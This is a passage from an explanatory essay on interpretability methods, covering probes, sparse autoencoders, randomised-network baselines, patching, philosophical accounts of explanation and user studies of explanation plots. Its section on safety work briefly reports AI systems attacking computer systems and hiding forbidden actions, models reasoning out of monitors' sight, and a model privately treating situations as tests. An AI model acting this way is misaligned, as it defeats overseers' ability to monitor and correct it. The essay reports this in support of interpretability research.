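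The tiny loan network shows why that does not follow. Call its units u₁ = debt + rent and u₂ = debt − rent. A probe could recover every applicant's rent exactly:

rent = (u₁ − u₂) / 2

But rent has no effect on any score. Information enters a network through its inputs, and training doesn't necessarily remove what the network doesn't use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues, which found that probes could detect properties that language models never used.

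A flexible probe may even compute the answer itself. In the loan network,

debt × rent = (u₁² − u₂²) / 4

so a probe that can square its inputs could report the product of debt and rent, which the network never calculates. For this reason, researchers often restrict how complicated a probe can be.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property:

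- Information: the activity correlates with the property, so that a probe can succeed.
- Use: removing the information makes the network do worse at its task.
- Misrepresentation: transplanting the relevant activity from another input can make the network treat this input as if it had the property.

In the loan network, rent meets only the information criterion. Removing rent from both units leaves debt in each, so their sum is still 2 × debt. Debt meets all three criteria. Removing it leaves rent and −rent, which add up to 0 for every applicant. Transplanting the debt part of the activity from an applicant with a debt of 1 to one with a debt of 0 would give the second applicant a score of 2 instead of 0. A probe can show that the units carry information about a feature, but testing for use or misrepresentation requires an intervention.

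### Neurons and their descriptions

Researchers can also examine a network's individual units, or neurons, to see what each one responds to, without choosing a label in advance. Early results were discouraging. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts to represent uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

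Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activity x as a sum of a few components from a large collection:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, and each f is the strength of that pattern for the current input. A common version minimises

reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the strengths)

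where a larger λ leaves fewer components active. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each component most strongly and give it a name.

The components are often easier to interpret than neurons, but they depend on assumptions built into the method. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that only a few concepts are active at a time and that their patterns add together. The training objective also rewards accurate reconstruction of the activity, whether or not that activity affects the output.

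Naming thousands of neurons or components by hand would take too long, so researchers use language models to do it. In one common procedure, a model reads passages that strongly activate a neuron and writes a description of what they share. A model then uses only the description to predict how active the neuron will be on other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

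Suppose a neuron is active on 12 passages out of 100, ten that mention the *Titanic* and two about steam engines. The description "mentions the *Titanic*" correctly predicts the ten and misses the two, which gives a correlation of 0.90. This score measures how well the description predicts when the neuron is active. It would still be 0.90 if the neuron had no effect on the rest of the network, so a high score doesn't show what the neuron's activity does.

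*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, describes a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* but also seemed to have several unrelated functions. Closer inspection showed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". An automatic tool had missed this because it considered only the preceding text.

Cammarata argues that researchers were wrong to give up on single neurons. In 2023 a project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

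On this view, many apparent mixtures develop from a single theme. One neuron responded to the letters "iy" early in training, later to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different measures, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job rather than two.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) summarises another result from Goodfire. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss, the measure of error used in training, by only 2.9%. This intervention suggests that the model's performance depends mostly on strong activations. That is encouraging for automatic descriptions, which rely mainly on those activations, but it does not show that any particular description is right.

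### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the fish's brain where the signal had a statistically significant relationship to the task. The error was to run a very large number of tests without correcting for how many there were. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, 10,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 500 false positives.

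Méloux and colleagues ran an equivalent experiment in AI. They gave the language model BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing. They then ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and averaged the activity over the words of each sentence. At each layer they calculated the principal components, which are the directions in which the activity varies most. Several components correlated significantly with sentiment. A simple probe also did better than chance at predicting the sentiment of sentences outside its training data.

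Running many tests may explain some of the correlated components, but it explains the probe's success on new sentences less convincingly. The probe more likely succeeds because even a random network responds consistently to the same word. "Wonderful" produces one pattern and "dreadful" another, and the average over a sentence keeps traces of these patterns. If so, the random network contains information about sentiment, just as the loan network contains information about rent, but this does not mean that it has learned to recognise sentiment.

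Other methods can also give misleading results on untrained networks. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image to which a network's output is most sensitive. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that saliency maps can look plausible even when the network's weights have been randomised. A map that outlines a bird may therefore reflect the shape of the bird in the picture more than anything the network has learned. In 2025 Heap and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders also find apparently interpretable components in language models with random weights.

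### Testing against randomised networks

Méloux and colleagues propose applying the same method to many randomised copies of a network and checking whether the trained network does better. For a probe, the measure could be its accuracy. With B randomised copies, the test calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that do at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely match the trained one. Méloux and colleagues used 20 random copies. If no copy matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one copy does, p is 2/21, or about 0.095. The result is therefore significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 only if no copy matches the trained network.

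They applied the test to a trained BERT, using 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes at every layer predicted sentiment much better than guessing, which researchers might ordinarily report as a finding about every layer. But when they compared these probes with probes of the randomised copies, no layer passed. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed, and their advantage over the randomised copies was much smaller than their advantage over guessing. In a third experiment, they tried to read the locations of places from a small language model's activity, and its final layers passed.

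BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite this result. Its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and a layer fails the test if even one copy scores well by chance. A network that passes may not use the information, since training might add information that never affects the output. Méloux and colleagues themselves describe ruling out such artefacts as "a very low bar".

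### Switching parts off and swapping them

To find out what a network uses, researchers change its activity and observe the output. In ablation, they switch off part of the network, for example by setting its activity to zero or to its average. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy some of the activity from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. Both methods can show that a part affects the output.

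It can still be hard to say what the part does. For example, two applicants might both have a debt of 1, but one has a high rent of 1 and the other has a low rent of −1.

| Calculation | Debt + rent unit | Debt − rent unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-rent applicant | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Low-rent applicant | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Low-rent applicant, with the debt + rent unit copied from the high-rent applicant | 2 | 2 | 4 |
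| Low-rent applicant, with both units copied | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| High-rent applicant, with the debt + rent unit set to its average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Copying one unit raises the low-rent applicant's score from 2 to 4. The copied unit combines rent with debt, and the new state matches that of an applicant with a debt of 2 and a rent of 0. Because the applicants differ only in rent, an analyst might miss this and conclude that the network adds two points for a high rent.

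Ablation can mislead in a different way. Switching off the debt + rent unit changes the network's output to debt − rent, so rent affects the damaged network's scores even though it had no effect on the intact network's.

Similar problems occur in real networks. Méloux and colleagues cite two studies of patching. Makelov and colleagues (2023) found that patching a selected part of the activity can switch on an alternative pathway and create the illusion of an explanation. Zhang and Nanda (2024) found that the results of patching depended on the experimental setup.

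### Several explanations for one behaviour

Redundancy can also mislead an analyst who tests units one at a time. Suppose a network calculates debt in two separate units and outputs twice the larger value. For an applicant with a debt of 1, setting either unit alone to zero leaves the score at 2, so neither appears to matter, but setting both to zero lowers the score to 0. McGrath and colleagues reported this kind of redundancy in language models in 2023 and called it the "hydra effect", after the monster that grew new heads.

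Redundancy also produces competing explanations of the same behaviour. Many researchers look for a circuit, a small part of a network that can reproduce a behaviour by itself. In the network with two debt units, a circuit containing either unit would reproduce the score of 2. Researchers who have searched very small networks exhaustively have found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in random networks.

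In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm, such as "add the two numbers, then check whether the total exceeds ten", and look for parts of the network that correspond to its variables. The match is good if changing the total in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activity in the network. Although this test uses interventions, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing methods can, in general, produce explanations even for random networks. A sufficiently complicated rule for matching variables to activity can supply the algorithm's structure itself, much as a flexible probe can compute the answer it is supposed to detect.

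Méloux and colleagues trace these problems to a lack of identifiability, which means that the evidence does not single out one explanation. They describe an interpretability task by three choices: the questions an explanation must answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and the way of measuring error. An explanation's error is then

error = average distance between its answers and the network's true answers

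The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error, ignoring differences the researchers have agreed not to count. For the tiny loan network, "double the debt" and "add debt + rent to debt − rent" both have zero error if the questions concern only inputs and outputs. Asking what the network outputs when the debt + rent unit is set to zero distinguishes them. The two-unit explanation correctly predicts debt − rent, while "double the debt" makes no prediction because it has no such unit.

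Asking a wider range of questions can rule out more explanations, but each question requires more experiments. Allowing fewer kinds of explanation also leaves fewer candidates, but it may exclude the best one. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report their uncertainty, for instance by giving all the explanations that fit the evidence instead of just one.

The effect of a particular ablation is identifiable because the experiment measures it directly. But it is uncertain whether a unit with a large effect is where the mechanism is located. In the network with two debt units, an accurate account would include both units and the fact that either one is enough for this applicant.

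### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Méloux and colleagues hold that a network has no single correct explanation, because the right description depends on what people want to do with it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that purposes matter, but they think there is also something definite to discover. In their view, a network that handles new cases successfully contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the quantities it computes and the steps that connect them.

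They call a human explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that it matches the network's activity at each stage, not just its outputs. For example, the rule "double the debt" gives the same scores as the tiny loan network but leaves out both of the network's internal units.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that meet four conditions:

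1. *Model-level*: the explanation is about the neural network itself, and not the larger software system that may give it prompts and tools.
2. *Ontic*: it refers to real entities, not only to idealisations that help people predict the model's behaviour.
3. *Causal-mechanistic*: it follows the causes step by step from input to output, without unexplained gaps.
4. *Falsifiable*: some possible observation could show that it is wrong.

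A successful probe does not meet the causal-mechanistic condition, because it shows a correlation and leaves out the steps that lead to the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with the kind described by Salmon's statistical relevance theory. Reading a chatbot's written reasoning does not meet the model-level condition, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not consider such work useless.

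An explanation can meet all four conditions and still be incomplete. In the network with two debt units, a circuit through either unit refers to something real, traces a path to the output and could fail a test, but it doesn't show that the other circuit exists. The conditions are therefore more useful for ruling out correlations than for choosing between rival mechanisms.

These definitions come from the philosophy of science, and the people who proposed them think the field needs more of it. Grimsley and colleagues complain that most researchers in language processing assume they will recognise an explanation when they see it, which makes it hard to judge whether a method has succeeded. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that every method depends on theory, as the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders show. They also argue that researchers cannot say how precise an explanation should be without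 knowing its purpose. Someone who wants to guarantee that a critical system is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to nudge its behaviour.

Philosophy can also reveal assumptions on which a whole field depends. Ayonrinde and Jaburi identify one they call "explanatory optimism", the conjecture that people can understand most or all of what matters in a network's behaviour. A network might instead rely on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that the conjecture is true, but say that a convincing argument against it should make researchers reconsider their work.

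The attention debate shows that a philosophical argument can also rule out too much. Harding's criteria seem a better model because researchers can test each one with an experiment.

### From complete explanations to safety work

Two leading AI companies have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, reported that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to work aimed directly at safety problems. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly tried to break networks into interpretable components and describe how these interact to produce behaviour, which is close to what the new mechanists ask of an explanation. It now focuses on research likely to help with safety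 immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe what models do at different levels of abstraction.

Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Developers often monitor a model by reading its outputs and written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Some researchers still hope for a fuller explanation. Only weeks earlier, Cammarata had argued that the prospects were far better than researchers had feared.

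Monitoring a model and investigating it require different kinds of evidence. A monitor only has to raise the alarm at the right times, so a correlation may be enough if it continues to hold in new situations. A falling barometer, for example, is enough to warn of a storm. An investigator who wants to know why a model misbehaved needs to find out what would have changed its behaviour, which a correlation cannot show.

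Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together to translate a model's activity into ordinary language and back (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One copy describes a vector of activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. The descriptions still became more informative as training went on.

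Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so in its output. A good reconstruction shows that a description contains information about the activity, but not that the activity influenced what the model did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had good reason to check their case studies with independent methods, including varying the prompts.

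Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether single neurons could help with such work. Each neuron they studied multiplies its activity by a fixed vector and adds the result to the model's running internal state, so researchers can examine both what activates the neuron and what it contributes. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer the model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods, which is direct evidence that they affect the output.

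Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning", training intended to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor who checked only the model's answers could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

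## Do people understand a model better after seeing such graphs?

Researchers have to run experiments on people to find out what readers learn from a graph, because comparing the graph with the model can only show whether the graph is accurate. The results of these experiments vary widely, partly because researchers use "understanding" to mean several different things.

### Feeling, predicting, checking and deciding

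Researchers can most easily measure whether people feel that they understand, because they can ask for a rating. *ContextualSHAP* (2025), which adds written summaries to SHAP plots, calls this "perceived understandability" and treats it as subjective. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts' verdicts on a SHAP plot ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me".

In a stricter test, participants study some cases with explanations, then predict the model's output for new cases. Researchers should hide the explanations while participants predict, because an explanation can give the answer away. If a method used red whenever the model output "wolf" and blue whenever it output "husky", people could score perfectly without learning anything about the model.

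Researchers test whether people can spot errors by asking them which outputs are wrong, or by planting a fault and seeing who finds it. They can also ask people to make decisions with the model's advice and check whether an explanation makes those decisions more accurate. To do this, they must separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does so by revealing the two in stages.

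According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey of user studies found inconsistent results for trust, understanding and task performance, so an improvement on one measure may not carry over to the others.

### Data scientists who trusted the plots too much

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists, who ought to read these graphs well. The researchers first interviewed six about everyday problems in their work, then built similar problems into a task for 11 data scientists. Each participant received census records, a model that predicted who earned over $50,000, and a tool for plotting the model's behaviour. Six of the 11 had a generalised additive model, which comes with a curve for each feature. The other five had SHAP plots of a model built from decision trees.

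The task contained six problems, and participants found 2.5 on average, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding one. Ten of the 11 participants doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, but only one noticed that the records listed federal employees under three different names. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

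Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw genuine plots. The others saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This second group had less confidence in the model, but they were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable and just as ready to deploy the model.

Only 5.6% of respondents could accurately describe the score axis on a plot of a single prediction, and only 1.9% could do so for the other kinds of plot. Respondents with more experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Respondents read the additive model's curves more accurately than the SHAP plots.

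The research shows that people can feel they understand a plot without knowing what its axis means. It cannot show that the plots made anyone's judgement worse, because neither part of it included a group without plots.

Later work supports this. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) studied 818 people, mostly non-experts, using plots of a loan model that favoured men. Among the 438 who saw plots from existing tools, the correlation between how well people felt they understood and how well they did when tested was only 0.33. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49. Squaring these correlations shows that people's own ratings account for about 11% of the variation in test scores in the newer study and 24% in the older one.

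The newer study is more encouraging about trust. People who understood the biased model better tended to trust it less, apparently because they noticed the bias. Trust rose when Kaufman and colleagues switched to a fairer model, but it also rose when they kept the biased model and redesigned the plot so that people noticed less of the bias.

Their test of understanding covered only whether the model would approve a loan, which feature mattered most and which features pushed towards each decision. LIME's bar charts show this information directly, and people who used them had the highest average score, 41.2. People who saw "ceteris-paribus" plots, which show how the model's output for one applicant would change if a single entry changed, averaged only 23.9. They had to work out each feature's importance for themselves. The ranking might have been reversed if the test had used what-if questions,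 such as what would happen to an applicant who worked ten more hours a week.

### Predicting an image classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heat maps help people predict an image classifier's answers. They gathered data from 1,150 people online, and their three main experiments used 723 participants who passed quality checks. In each of three sessions, a participant saw five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images.

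Some participants also saw heat maps during training, but nobody saw them during the tests. A control group received maps of eye-catching areas, made without using the classifier, in case any map at all would make people pay closer attention. The measure of usefulness was

usefulness = accuracy after training with maps / accuracy after training without maps

In the first task, the classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves by their backgrounds, such as snow or grass. Half of the images were ones it got wrong, so participants could not succeed just by recognising the animals. The second task used leaves from two families that most people cannot tell apart, and the third used two species of fox that the classifier often confused. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the final session. Guessing would give 50%. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad are methods for making heat maps.

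| Task | No map | Map made without the classifier | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9 | 61.4 | 84.1 | 78.0 |
| Leaves | 78.6 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 86.3 |
| Foxes | 58.8 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 61.4 |

For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM's usefulness in this session was 84.1 / 62.9, or about 1.34. Over all three sessions, three of the six methods tested gave a statistically significant improvement on this task, three did for leaves, and none did for foxes.

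Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show which parts of an image a classifier relies on, but not which features of those parts matter. A highlighted patch of snow is clear enough without that information. But if a map highlights the ears of both foxes, the reader still does not know whether their shape, size or colour made the difference.

They also compared each method's usefulness with its result on a common test of faithfulness, which removes the most strongly highlighted pixels and measures how far the classifier's score falls. More faithful methods were no more useful, and may have been slightly less so. The comparison covered only six methods and three tasks, but it is a reason not to assume that people will learn more from a more faithful map.

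### Judging whether the model is right

In an earlier experiment, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*) showed 320 laypeople photographs with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether each label was correct. Some participants also saw a heat map, while others saw three similar images from the training data.

On a mixture of everyday photographs and images altered to fool the classifier, people were right 72.4% of the time without an explanation, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 76.1% with the three similar images. On dog breeds, they were right 61.7% of the time without an explanation and 56.7% with one kind of heat map.

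Heat maps did better when Nguyen and colleagues considered only unaltered everyday photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs. People's accuracy rose from 84.8% without a map to as much as 88.8% with one. But some of the helpful maps came from a separate program that picks out the main object in a picture without using the classifier. These maps may have helped people look at the photograph more carefully without teaching them anything about the classifier.

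An explanation may also make people more likely to accept a model's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

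If a model is usually right, people can become more accurate just by agreeing with it more often. Suppose its advice on a yes-or-no question is right in 80 cases out of 100, and an explanation makes people 5 percentage points more likely to accept the advice, whether it is right or wrong. They will get four more of the 80 cases right and one more of the other 20 wrong. Their accuracy rises by three points, although they are no better at recognising the model's errors.

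### Evidence from many studies

The largest reviews compare a person working with AI to the better of the two working alone. They report the difference in standard deviations, as *g*, which is negative when the combination did worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found an average *g* of −0.23 across 370 comparisons from studies of mostly non-generative AI. Whether the AI gave explanations did not account for the differences between studies.

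Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the same 74 studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. *g* was −0.31 when people received explanations without this feedback and 0.3 when they received both, though the interval for the second figure (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

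This makes sense if people need experience to learn when an explanation signals a mistake. But the second figure comes from only 24 comparisons, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those with feedback may have differed in other ways.

*AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), from the same team as the 2024 review, uses AI agents to find and combine studies of generative AI. Across 420 papers, people gained more from AI when it provided an explanation, but people working with AI still did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). This is only indirect evidence about graphs, because *AutoAnalysis* left out simple predictive models. The link with explanations was also exploratory, so something else about those studies may account for it.

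The newer evidence supports the older finding that explanations help in some tasks and not in others. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two experiments and found that explanations reliably improved people's decisions about whether a text was deceptive, but made little difference when people judged whether a text was positive or negative. The paper proposes that explanations in the second task gave participants little information they did not already have.

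### What practitioners report

People who use these methods in their work are more positive about them than the experiments might suggest. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners for *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, a paper that also criticises how the field defines its goals. Fifteen respondents said the methods had helped significantly, 11 said moderately, and only one said not at all. Of all respondents, 70.6% had used feature attribution in a recent project, and 44.1% reported not knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

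The two groups of 15 could have no members in common. But 26 of the 34 reported significant or moderate help, so at least seven of those 26 must also have been unsure how to check what they were using.

Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more inclined to take part. People who had given up on the methods would also have had less reason to answer questions about a recent project. The sample is small, and 70.6% of participants worked in academia, so the results cannot establish how often the methods help in industry.

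How respondents checked explanations also limits what their reports can show. The most common method, used by 44.1%, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. This favours plots that look sensible, but in Carriero and colleagues' simulated hospital, a good diagnostic model produced a plot that looked medically wrong. Another 23.5% did not check faithfulness or assumed it, and only 11.8% ran user studies.

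Self-reports are good evidence that people find the methods worth using, but weaker evidence that they understood their models. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study were confident even though they missed most of the problems. A reported benefit is stronger evidence when the respondent could observe it, such as a bug that disappeared after a fix.

### Finding bugs and data leaks

The defenders' strongest case is debugging, which 52.9% of the respondents gave as a goal. Even critics of explainable AI, such as Afroogh and colleagues, accept that its tools are useful for debugging.

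One of the problems Kaur and colleagues planted shows how a graph can help. They took 10% of the people who earned over $50,000 and replaced their ages with 38, the average age, to imitate how the common practice of filling in missing values with the average can go wrong. Being 38 then became a sign of high income. This is a data leak, meaning the training data contain a clue to the answer that will be missing when someone uses the model on new cases.

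The model learned the clue, and its predictions rose sharply at age 38. The plot for age showed this spike, and four of the 11 participants questioned it. A survey respondent asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Another participant accepted the spike, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Heat maps also helped people discover that the husky classifier relied on the background. Researchers had created the fault in both cases, so the experiments show that graphs can expose such problems, but not how often they do so in practice. A simple chart of income by age in the training data might also have revealed the spike at 38.

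A graph can be useful to a developer even if it does not explain the model's behaviour. If it shows a spike at age 38, the developer can inspect the records of 38-year-olds, correct any errors and retrain the model. If the spike disappears, the developer has found its cause by intervening. If the errors were not the cause, retraining will usually reveal that too. A rejected applicant who receives a misleading plot cannot run this test.

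### Defining explanation by understanding

Some researchers define a good explanation by its effect on the person who receives it. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), for example, describes interpretability as a match between a system's behaviour and what the user expects of it. Philosophers have more detailed accounts of understanding, but the experiments already limit what such a definition can mean.

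Explainability cannot mean the feeling of understanding. People found the rearranged plots as reasonable as the genuine ones, so by that standard both would count equally as explanations.

Defining understanding as the ability to predict what the model will do is more promising, but it makes explanation depend on the task and the reader. Grad-CAM would explain the husky classifier but not the fox classifier, and a SHAP plot might explain a model to an experienced data scientist but not to a beginner. Someone who holds this view can accept that, but they couldn't call a graph an explanation until they had tested it on the people it was for.

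The choice of test cases also matters. Someone who had seen only the plot of the bank's scores against rent could pass a test that used only ordinary applicants' records. The test must include altered records to rule out the rent plot. It would then require much the same thing as Woodward's theory, which is correct answers to what-if questions, but the reader would also have to be able to work them out.

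## Can a simplified or partly false account of a model explain it?

A person can often predict a model's output from a simplified rule that is wrong about how the model works. Many theories of explanation would not count such a rule as an explanation, because they require both the explanation and what it explains to be true, a condition philosophers call factivity. Páez gives the usual argument for this condition in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Without factivity, we would have to accept that fire was once explained by phlogiston, an imaginary substance that burning things were supposed to release.

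Factivity, the requirement that an explanation be true, creates a dilemma for explaining large neural networks. A complete list of a network's weights and operations is true but nobody can make sense of it, while a readable bar chart or small decision tree leaves things out or gets them wrong. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes the first failure as "model-faithful rationales that no one can use" and the second as friendly stories only weakly connected to what the model did.

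Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "explanatory optimism" for the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn. If the conjecture is correct, each network has some account that is both true and readable, and the dilemma disappears. But researchers do not yet have such accounts of large networks.

### Why complexity might not matter

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that no network can be too complex to explain. In one of their examples, a steel ball moves across a table because someone has brought a magnet near it. We can derive the movement from the law that magnets attract metals like steel. Adding friction, the magnet's distance and more detailed laws makes the derivation longer, but the conclusion still follows from laws and facts, so the derivation is still an explanation on Hempel's theory.

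Their indefeasibility thesis is that adding complexity to an explanation does not make the phenomenon less explainable. They argue the same for Hempel's statistical version, Salmon's causal-mechanical theory and the new mechanists' account, since a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism.

Their main example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density, a risk factor for cancer. In tests it agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time. An explanation of one classification would have this form:

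laws: the network's structure and weights, which determine how it turns an image into output values, and the rule that it picks the most probable category

facts: the numbers that make up this image

therefore: the network classifies the image as "dense"

Few people could follow this derivation in full. Erasmus and colleagues reply that explanation differs from understanding. Whether something is an explanation depends on how its statements relate to the outcome, while understanding also depends on the person. An engineer might understand an explanation that a radiologist does not. On their view, the more accurate models that researchers often call less explainable are only harder to understand.

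Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. One way to do this is to explain fewer cases. For example, if a network has learned to output the absolute value of its input x, the simpler rule "output = x" explains its outputs for positive numbers. Another is to approximate. They describe LIME and SHAP as methods that focus on cases near a particular input and fit a simpler model to them.

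These two ways differ in whether they preserve the truth. The rule "output = x" is exactly right for positive numbers. But suppose that a bank's model squares the debt, and that someone approximates it near a debt of 1 with a straight line:

model: output = debt²

approximation: output = 2 × debt − 1

At a debt of 1.1, the model outputs 1.21 and the line gives 1.20, but at a debt of −1, the model outputs 1 and the line gives −3. The line is useful near 1, but it is not the model's rule even there. Erasmus and colleagues say that an explanation must map accurately onto the world, so it is unclear whether an approximation like this is an explanation by their own standard.

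### Are the weights laws, and can anyone check them?

Páez argues in *Axe the X in XAI* that the indefeasibility thesis is either trivial or false. The thesis is trivial if "explanation" means the causes themselves, known or unknown, because every output has causes. If "explanation" means a true description that someone could give, Páez thinks the thesis is false for deep networks.

Páez's first objection is that a list of weights contains no laws. Hempel required laws to be general, not "conveniently telescoped summaries of finite sets of data". Páez thinks a description of a trained network is only a long list of particular facts about its weights.

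This is true of each weight separately, but together the weights determine an output for every possible input, including inputs nobody has entered. "The score is twice the debt" is likewise more than a summary of past applicants. But it describes only one bank's model, so Hempel might well have refused to call it a law. Woodward's theory avoids this problem because it requires only a generalisation that still holds when someone changes the inputs. Erasmus and colleagues, who consider the theory partly pragmatic, decided not to rely on it, but Páez suggests that it would suit machine learning better.

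Páez's second objection is that we cannot know which weights produced a given output, because many different settings of a network's weights can fit the training data equally well. But anyone who has the model's file can read the weights directly instead of inferring them from data. In the loan example, we cannot tell from the scores alone whether the network doubles the debt or adds debt + rent to debt − rent, but we can tell by opening the file. The objection does apply to people without the file, such as a rejected applicant or an outside auditor who can only submit inputs and observe outputs.

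In 2019, Páez also argued that many deep networks are random and so cannot be explained by examining their weights. Randomness in training affects which weights a network ends up with, but it need not make the trained network's behaviour random. *Axe the X in XAI* accepts that the trained model does not behave randomly.

Páez rejects the causal theories too, because a network's calculations are mathematical and do not transmit physical quantities as colliding particles do. The computer's circuits do transmit them, but different runs may use different circuits. This is a fair objection to applying Salmon's theory, but less of a problem for interventionism, since changing the debt entry changes the score whichever circuits do the arithmetic.

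Prasetya (2022) accepts that networks are explainable under the four theories Erasmus and colleagues discuss, but argues that they are not explainable under Kitcher's unification theory. Erasmus and Brunet summarise the objection as the claim that complexity can defeat a unifying explanation. Kitcher wanted science to derive many phenomena from a few patterns of argument, whereas a list of millions of weights yields the outputs of only one network. The indefeasibility thesis therefore depends on which theory of explanation we accept.

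### What the full list leaves unanswered

A patient might ask why the network classified her mammogram as "dense" and not as "heterogeneous", the next category down. The full derivation entails the answer but does not pick out what made the difference, because it includes every pixel and weight, even those that could have been different without changing the result.

The same thing happens on a small scale in the loan network that adds debt + rent to debt − rent. Its full calculation includes rent twice, although rent has no effect on the score. A reader can see that the rents cancel in a network this small, but would not notice it among millions of weights.

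Erasmus and colleagues accept that irrelevant premises make an explanation worse, but hold that it is still an explanation. They discuss the example of "hexed" salt, which dissolves in water like ordinary salt. Adding a claim about the hex does not invalidate the derivation that the salt will dissolve. But many philosophers gave up Hempel's theory because of cases like this one and John Jones's birth control pills.

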